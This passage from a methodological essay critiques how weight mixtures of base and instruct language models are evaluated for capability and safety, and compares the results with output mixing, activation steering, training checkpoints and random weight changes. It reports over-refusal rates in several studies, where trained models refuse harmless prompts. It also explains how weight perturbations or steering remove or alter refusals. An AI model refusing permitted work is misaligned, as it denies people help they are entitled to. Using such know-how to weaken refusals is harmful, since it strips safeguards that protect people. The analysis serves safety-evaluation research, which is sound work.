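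Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge have the same weakness. WMDP consists of four-option questions on knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause mass harm, and a lower score counts as safer. A model too damaged to understand the questions would score about 25% and look safer than any normal model. A drop in the WMDP score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the model keeps its scores on ordinary knowledge tests.

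### Choosing λ on the test questions

When several mixtures are compared, the best one's lead is usually partly luck. If nine mixtures were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. In a real sweep, every mixture answers the same questions, so the errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller. Some bias remains whenever the tester uses the same questions to choose λ and to report the result.

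Hu and colleagues compare mixing with temperature scaling, which needs labelled examples to set the temperature, and call their own method zero-shot. But choosing the best λ from benchmark scores uses labels too. Their full results make it possible to estimate how much this matters. The table shows the average gain over the better endpoint, in percentage points, across their SLERP sweeps of seven Gemma, Qwen and Llama models:

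| How λ is chosen | Gain on GPQA | Gain on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Best λ on the same test | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Best λ on the other test | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| λ = 0.5 for every model | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Most of the gain on MMLU-Pro remains when λ is fixed, but the gain on GPQA almost vanishes. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's gain of 0.6 points on GPQA becomes a loss of 1.7. Some of the difference may be real, since the best λ can vary between models and tests. But GPQA is small and its score is noisy, so one would expect selecting the best λ to inflate the gain most there.

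A tester can avoid reporting a lucky score by choosing λ on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half. The tester should also use the first half to choose between straight-line mixing, SLERP and other paths, because trying three paths at nine values of λ gives 27 chances to get a high score by luck. For refusal, the two halves should contain different requests, not paraphrases of the same ones.

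### Averages that hide opposite changes

Lucas and colleagues point out that the average loss can fall steadily along a line even if the outputs for individual examples do not change steadily. Average accuracy and refusal rates can also differ from the pattern in individual examples. In the coding sweep described earlier, the score stayed flat while the set of solved problems changed.

An average can barely change even when some of the results it combines change a lot, as an experiment of a different kind shows. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) tested whether language models can spot toxic comments by software developers. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered one DeepSeek model's overall accuracy only from 84% to 83%, but the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 54% to 42%. Better results on the much more common harmless comments must have made up for most of that loss.

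The study compares the two prompts with McNemar's test, which, like the paired comparison of neighbouring mixtures described earlier, counts the items that changed in each direction. With b and c again as the two counts, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 60 of 500 prompts change from answered to refused between two neighbouring mixtures, and 55 change back. The refusal rate rises by one point, and the test statistic is 0.22, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Yet 23% of the prompts switched between being answered and being refused. The test only measures the imbalance between the two kinds of change, so a report should give the count for each.

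Some of these changes will be noise from prompts near the boundary. If the model samples its answers, running the same mixture twice shows how many prompts give a different result even when the weights stay the same. Sorting the remaining changes by topic or type of request may show what the model is gaining and losing.

### A suspect safety curve

In their October 2025 preprint, Hu and colleagues warned that mixing an instruct model with its base model could weaken its safety training. The version published in 2026 adds a safety sweep for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It uses WMDP and ToxiGen, which Hu and colleagues describe as a test of generative toxicity. They treat a higher ToxiGen score as safer:

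| λ | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

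Taken at face value, Gemma's ToxiGen curve has two thresholds. The score stays flat up to λ = 0.5, it rises by 15 points between 0.5 and 0.9, and almost two thirds of the total improvement comes in the last step.

The first problem is that the *ToxiGen* scores probably measure how accurately the models detect hate speech, rather than how toxic their own output is. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of more than 274,000 toxic and benign sentences about 13 minority groups, generated by a language model partly to test and improve hate-speech detectors. Hu and colleagues ran their tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models, in which the *ToxiGen* task is to classify a text as hateful or not. If the scores do measure detection, a low score at small λ isn't evidence that mixing brings back toxic output.

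The flat stretch at 43.2% is also suspicious, because a model that answers "hateful" every time would score about 43%. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) used the same labelling rule on the same 940 test texts in *Self-Train, Then Buy*. After they removed 60 texts that overlapped with training data, 43.0% of the rest were labelled "hateful".

A tutorial for a different testing product, TrustyAI's *Toxicity Measurement*, provides further evidence. It reports that GPT-2 XL, a much older and weaker model, scored 43.19% on the task after an adjustment for answer length. That is 406 of the 940 texts, and Gemma's 43.2% is also 406. Two such different models would be unlikely to get exactly the same number right unless both were giving the same answer to every text. Gemma's 43.3% at λ = 0.4 and 0.5 corresponds to one more correct text. (TrustyAI interprets a lower score as less toxic, the opposite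 of Hu and colleagues' reading.)

Gemma's rise after λ = 0.5 may not show any growing ability either. If 43.2% of the texts are hateful and a mixture calls a share q of all texts hateful without regard to their content, its expected accuracy is

43.2q + 56.8(1 − q)

By this formula, the score of 45.9% at λ = 0.6 matches a model that answers "hateful" 80% of the time, and the 54.6% at λ = 0.7 matches one that does so 16% of the time. A model that never answers "hateful" would score 56.8%. The scores at λ = 0.8 and 0.9 are 1.3 and 1.4 points higher, within the standard error of 1.6 points. The whole curve up to λ = 0.9 is therefore consistent with the default answer changing from "hateful" to "not hateful". Qwen's mixtures, at 57.8% to 59.3%, are also close to the score for always answering "not hateful".

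Reporting accuracy separately for hateful and harmless texts would settle this. *Eureka* (2024) did so for a range of models and found that accuracy on toxic texts was often more than 40 points lower than on neutral ones. A default answer can also hide a model's ability, because the model may give hateful texts a higher probability of being hateful than harmless ones and still call everything hateful. Shubeli and colleagues avoid this by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart, whatever its default answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.915 on ToxiGen. An AUC for each mixture would show whether Gemma's ability to recognise hate speech grows gradually where the accuracy curve is flat.

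### The jump at the last step

Both models gain about 25 to 28 points on ToxiGen between λ = 0.9 and 1, after mixtures that hardly differ from one another. Other measures jump there too. This table compares the last step with the one before it in Hu and colleagues' SLERP sweeps:

| Model | MMLU-Pro ECE, 0.8 to 0.9 | MMLU-Pro ECE, 0.9 to 1 | IFEval, 0.8 to 0.9 | IFEval, 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
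| Gemma 3 4B | +0.059 | +0.115 | +11.1 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.035 | +0.103 | +9.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.029 | +0.137 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.020 | +0.154 | −0.2 | +14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.043 | +0.202 | +3.0 | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.046 | +0.174 | −1.3 | +14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.005 | +0.127 | +6.7 | +33.8 |

The calibration error jumps in the last tenth of the path in all seven models. Three families of models with different post-training are unlikely to all have a real threshold there. A simpler explanation would be that Hu and colleagues tested the instruct models differently from the mixtures.

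The chat template is one possible cause. Hu and colleagues say they followed the prompting of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, tells users to apply the chat template to instruct models, while lm-evaluation-harness' entry points apply none by default. Anyone who followed these instructions and counted the mixtures as base models would have switched prompt formats exactly at λ = 1. In one such mismatch, a user called Pretergeek could not reproduce some leaderboard scores, and a reply traced the discrepancy to the template settings.

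It is only a suspicion that the mixtures and the instruct model were tested under different conditions. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma gains less than a point on IFEval in the last step, from λ = 0.9 to 1, though a change of template might be expected to help it on that test. A missing stop marker or a configuration copied from the base model could also affect some tests and not others. At λ = 1.1, the same Gemma has an ECE of 0.548, slightly above the instruct model's 0.533, whereas the trend of the mixtures would have put it near 0.5. Either the researchers tested the extrapolated models under the same conditions as the instruct model, or the calibration error really does rise sharply between 0.9 and 1.

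Testing mixtures at λ = 0.95 and 0.99, with and without the template, would separate these explanations. If the 0.99 mixture, which is almost the instruct model, scores about 58% on ToxiGen without the template and 86% with it, the jump comes from the prompt. If it scores high in both formats, either the threshold lies in the weights or something else differed between the original tests. Running the instruct model through the merging software, as in the endpoint control described earlier, would also help.

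Until someone runs these checks, comparisons of the mixtures with the base model are more reliable than comparisons with the instruct model. The improvement in calibration over the instruct model depends on the suspect last step, while the peak in MMLU-Pro accuracy relative to the base model does not. This dependence is strongest for Llama. Almost all of the increase in its ECE from post-training appears in that step, with ECE rising from 0.059 to only 0.064 over the first nine tenths of the path and then to 0.191.

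### Whether a mixture can be less safe than the base model

Hu and colleagues state that "no merged model is less safe" than the public base model. But if one reads the scores as they do, their own table shows that each of the eighteen mixtures is less safe than its base model on at least one of two tests, ToxiGen and WMDP. All nine Qwen mixtures score lower on ToxiGen than the Qwen base model, with a minimum of 57.8% against 60.3%. Six of the nine also score higher on WMDP, with a maximum of 62.5% against 60.8%. All nine Gemma mixtures score higher on WMDP than the Gemma base model.

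The differences are small. If the scores were independent, the 2.5-point drop on ToxiGen would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. WMDP has roughly 3,700 questions, so the largest increases, 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Gemma, would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The results don't prove that mixing makes a model more dangerous, but they don't support a claim that it never does.

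The WMDP increases are also to be expected from the study's other results, because mixing improves scores on general multiple-choice tests and WMDP is a multiple-choice test. Qwen's MMLU-Pro and WMDP scores both peak at λ = 0.7, which looks like a benefit on MMLU-Pro and a risk on WMDP.

A mixture of the base and instruct models could be less safe than the base model, although Hu and colleagues also argue that any mixture must be at least as safe because the base model is already public. Their main finding is that mixtures can outperform both endpoints, and nothing restricts this to harmless abilities. A mixture may also combine one endpoint's knowledge with the other's ability to follow instructions. At λ = 0.4, the Gemma mixture already follows about twice as many of IFEval's instructions as the base model does. If it has not yet started to refuse harmful requests, it could be more useful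 than the base model to someone who wants to do harm, and neither ToxiGen nor WMDP tests whether a model refuses.

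## Checking the result against other ways of varying the dose

A weight sweep follows one line between two models, so a threshold found on it may be specific to that line. Testers can check this with checkpoints saved during training, or by mixing the two models' outputs, pushing a model's internal activity towards refusal, or changing its weights at random. The threshold has more support if any of the first three methods reproduces it, or if random weight changes do not.

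### Checkpoints saved during training

A tester can vary the amount of training by using checkpoints from partway through a stage. Testing a checkpoint takes as much compute as testing a mixture, but if nobody saved the checkpoint, the tester has to repeat the training. Unlike mixtures, checkpoints can show which of two behaviours the model learned first.

The number of training steps is a poor match for λ, because weights can change much faster early in a stage. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that reinforcement learning made most of its weight changes in the first 200 to 400 steps. A checkpoint from early in a long run could therefore be most of the way to the final model. To place a checkpoint θ_t on the sweep, a tester can find the closest mixture:

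λ_t = (θ_t − θ_before)·δ / ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the update vector. Suppose a model has two weights, the whole update is (3, 4), and the weights have changed by (3, 0) at the checkpoint. Then λ_t is 9/25, or 0.36. But the closest mixture, with a change of (1.08, 1.44), is 2.4 units from the checkpoint, almost half the length of the update. The mixture and the checkpoint may well behave differently, so this distance is worth reporting along with λ_t.

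In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion and saved a checkpoint after each of twelve passes through the data (epochs). By the fourth epoch, the refusal rate had risen from 9.5% to 84.8% on these requests and from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At the twelfth epoch, the model refused 83.4% of the political requests, so the rise in those refusals came in the first third of training.

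The separation d between harmful and harmless prompts, calculated from these rates, falls from 0.74 to 0.38. The model became far more cautious, with no sign that it got better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The fall is uncertain because 2% of the 250 XSTest prompts is only five prompts.

Over-refusal also depended on the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless requests to one run, written on the same subjects as the harmful political requests. At the fourth epoch, this run refused 4.2% of new harmless counterparts, compared with 32.9% without the added data, and 87.7% of the matching harmful requests, compared with 91.9%. The separation rose from 1.8 to 2.9. A tester should therefore take checkpoints from the same run as the sweep's later endpoint, because another run with the same goal may have a very different over-refusal curve.

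Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models on refusals alone. The refusal rate for harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps. The rate for harmless prompts passed 80% by step 10 in three models and by step 30 in the other two.

In a less extreme run, where 70% of the examples were helpful answers, one model, ALLaM 7B, refused 19.4% of harmless prompts before training, 39.9% at checkpoint 50 and 19.5% at checkpoint 200. A weight sweep from the original model to checkpoint 200 could correctly show a refusal rate of about 19% for every mixture of the two models' weights, yet miss the rise at checkpoint 50. A sweep that disagrees with the checkpoints may still be a good guide to how the endpoints differ, but it doesn't show how training produced the difference.

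### Mixing outputs instead of weights

Output mixing runs both models side by side and leaves their weights alone. At each point in an answer, both models score every possible next token, and the program mixes the scores:

z(λ) = (1 − λ) z_before + λ z_after

The method picks a token using the mixed scores, adds it to the answer and repeats. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used it to vary the strength of alignment. The method can't produce a broken network, though answers can still become incoherent far beyond λ = 1. Running two models doubles the decoding time and memory, and in this basic form the models must share a vocabulary.

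λ has a clearer meaning here than in a weight sweep. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of preference training is

π_after(y) ∝ π_before(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π is the probability of the whole answer. Mixing the logarithms of these probabilities replaces r(y)/β with λr(y)/β, which gives the ideal result for a penalty of β/λ. The mixture at λ = 0.5 therefore stands in for a model trained with twice the penalty. The match is only approximate in practice, because the program mixes one token at a time and real training doesn't reach the ideal. It also doesn't apply to a sweep that includes SFT, which has no such reward.

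Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by retraining models with different penalties. In a summarisation task, the mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates. But as λ rose above 1, they differed more and more in how often they gave the better of two summaries a higher probability.

The researchers also used a sweep to predict the result of new training and then checked the prediction, which is rarely done. For the chat model Zephyr 7B, mixtures of the SFT and DPO versions scored nearly as well on MT-Bench at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1. They guessed that a model trained with twice the penalty would chat about as well and keep more of its mathematical ability. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, and did better at mathematics.

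For refusal, output mixing provides a baseline with almost no extra computation. The refusal margin between two fixed opening tokens is the difference between two mixed scores, so it changes linearly with λ. A tester can therefore calculate from the endpoints where each prompt's preferred opening flips, and draw the predicted curve without running any mixtures. If a prompt is predicted to flip at λ = 0.4 but flips at 0.7 in the weight sweep, interactions between the changed weights have delayed it.

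The opening of an answer doesn't always determine the rest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that making a model open with a refusal token led to an actual refusal only about a third of the time. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes mixing outputs for only the first few tokens, usually six, after which one model continues alone. With six mixed tokens, a mathematics model began by refusing and then complied, so the researchers mixed 20 for that model. A tester should therefore check the predicted curve against some complete answers.

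Some newer forms of output mixing are less suitable for a sweep. *ALIGNBEAM* can combine models with different vocabularies, which would help when post-training has added tokens. But *To Intervene or Not* (2026) sets the mixing weight separately for each token, based on the two models' confidence, so there is no fixed λ to plot. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes training one model to imitate the mixed outputs. This avoids running two models, but the extra training becomes part of what the tester measures. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) also aims for adjustable strength in a single model.

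If weight mixing and output mixing switch behaviour at about the same point, broken weights are unlikely to explain the switch. This agreement is less informative for a small update, because both methods change the scores almost linearly and should agree anyway. Both methods also use the same grader and decoding rule, so a threshold created by either one will appear in both curves.

### Adding a direction to internal activity

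Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The tester records the activity at one layer for harmful prompts that the model refuses and for harmless prompts that it answers, then subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference gives a direction r, which the tester adds to the activity h with strength α:

h′ = h + αr

This requires access to the model's internals but no training. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used only 32 prompts of each kind to find a direction. They steered Gemma 2 9B with eleven directions, each taken from a different kind of refusal. A direction based on general safety refusals gave these results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

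| Strength | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 25 |
| 30 | 97 | 59 |
| 60 | 100 | 99 |

Over-refusal rises steadily here, while refusal of harmful prompts is already near its maximum at the lowest strength. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model should refuse half of each kind. If it did, weak steering cut over-refusal from 50% to 25%. But the unsteered Llama 3 8B refused 44% of harmful and 26% of harmless prompts, so Gemma's true starting rates may not be 50% either. In a finer series on Llama, refusal of harmful prompts rose gradually from 44% to 58% over four steps.

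Many of the eleven directions were quite different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet they all produced about the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and their effects differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. Similar curves from steering and from a weight sweep are therefore weak evidence that both work through the same internal mechanism.

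A stricter test is to measure how far each weight mixture has moved the activity along the direction, s(λ) = h_λ · r, and plot the refusal rate against s for both the weight sweep and steering. If the two curves coincide, the update probably produces refusals largely through that direction. If refusals jump in the weight sweep while s rises steadily, but steering by the same amounts produces no jump, something else in the update causes the jump.

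Steering strengths are not comparable between models. To reach near-total refusal, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that steering raised refusals strongly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and least in Gemma models. A steering curve can therefore provide evidence for the shape of a weight sweep, or for the order in which refusal and over-refusal appear, but not for a particular value of λ.

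Other work also found gradual changes. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless prompts rose gradually with steering strength, and by more than with random directions. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found mostly smooth changes in three models that answer questions about images. However, those models were declining harmless questions under a cautious prompt, which may work differently from refusing a harmful request.

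Random directions sometimes have as much effect as the chosen one. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) added a direction linked to flattery while fine-tuning three Qwen3.5 models on flattering answers, then removed it before testing. The models learned much less flattery as a result. They also refused more in some cases, but random directions could match or exceed that gain. Even for flattery, the chosen direction had a clear advantage over random ones only at small strengths. This experiment varied the dose during training, so it is only indirect evidence about steering a finished model.

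*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used three random directions as a control for steering. None had an effect when it was smaller than the model's typical activity, but one disrupted many refusals at a very large strength. A steering curve therefore needs random controls at every strength.

### Random changes to the weights

Random weight changes measure how much disturbance a behaviour can withstand. The method needs repeated tests, but no second model or training. Peng, Chen and colleagues applied it to chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They scaled a random direction to the length of the weights in each layer, so a strength of 0.1 changed every layer by a tenth of its length. They then varied the strength and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each model refused.

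In all four models, the refusal rate stayed about the same near the original weights and then fell almost all at once, while capability peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals hold a "safety basin", and it was wider in a larger model. The models still wrote fluent text outside the basin, so garbled answers don't explain the fall in refusals.

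The step may partly reflect prompts with similar refusal margins, as it may in a weight sweep. The researchers also always chose the most likely token and detected refusals by keyword, so each answer counted as either a refusal or not.

To compare a safety basin with a sweep, a tester has to measure both on the same scale. Suppose the update is 5% as long as the weights and refusals disappear between λ = 1 and λ = 0.6, a change of 2% of the weights' length. If refusals survive random changes of up to 20%, their loss in the sweep is specific to the update. If random changes of 2% also remove them, the switch point may only mark the edge of a fragile region around the later model.

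Matching the length of a random direction isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because a random direction changes every weight, whereas reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of them in the experiments by Runwal and colleagues. The sign-reversing placebo from the section on setting up a sweep is a better match because it changes the same weights as training, by the same amounts.

### Reading the patterns together

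These readings assume that every method uses the same prompts, chat template and grader:

| Pattern | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Weight and output mixing switch at a similar λ, and random changes of equal size have no effect | The threshold reflects a real difference between the two models |
| The weight sweep jumps or dips where output mixing changes smoothly | Mixed weights are interacting, or mixing has damaged the model |
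| Both kinds of mixing jump, but the refusal margins change steadily | The threshold comes from the scoring, the decoding rule or very similar prompts |
| Checkpoints show a rise or dip that the mixtures lack | Training had a temporary effect that the endpoints don't preserve |
| Steering raises refusals smoothly, but the weight sweep jumps | The update does more than push steadily towards refusal |
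| Random changes of equal size also remove refusals | Refusal is fragile, and the switch point says little about the dose |

### Studies that used two methods on the same models

Liu and colleagues mixed the outputs of Zephyr's SFT and DPO versions and, separately, their weights, from λ = 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. Weight mixing worked but gave lower MT-Bench scores than output mixing. Some of the quality lost in a weight sweep can therefore come from mixing the weights, even between two successive training stages. MT-Bench measures the quality of chat answers, so the test doesn't show whether refusal would switch at the same λ under both methods.

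Peng and colleagues measured refusal both under random weight changes and along a sweep from the base version of Llama 2 7B to its chat version. With the chat model's template, mixtures close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model, so refusals survived small changes in this direction as well as in random ones. But the researchers didn't put the two distances on a common scale. They also didn't test harmless requests, so the sweep doesn't show how over-refusal varies.

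The refusal rate measured at the base model's end of that sweep is also unreliable. It is too high because the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt when given the chat template, and the keyword detector counted this as a refusal.

Kasliwal and colleagues compared activation steering with weight updates on the same models. They used steering strengths tuned to produce high refusal rates, so they compared chosen settings rather than full curves. No published study seems to compare the switch points for both refusal and over-refusal across two of these methods. Output mixing would be the easiest to add to an existing weight sweep, because it uses the same two checkpoints and the same λ.
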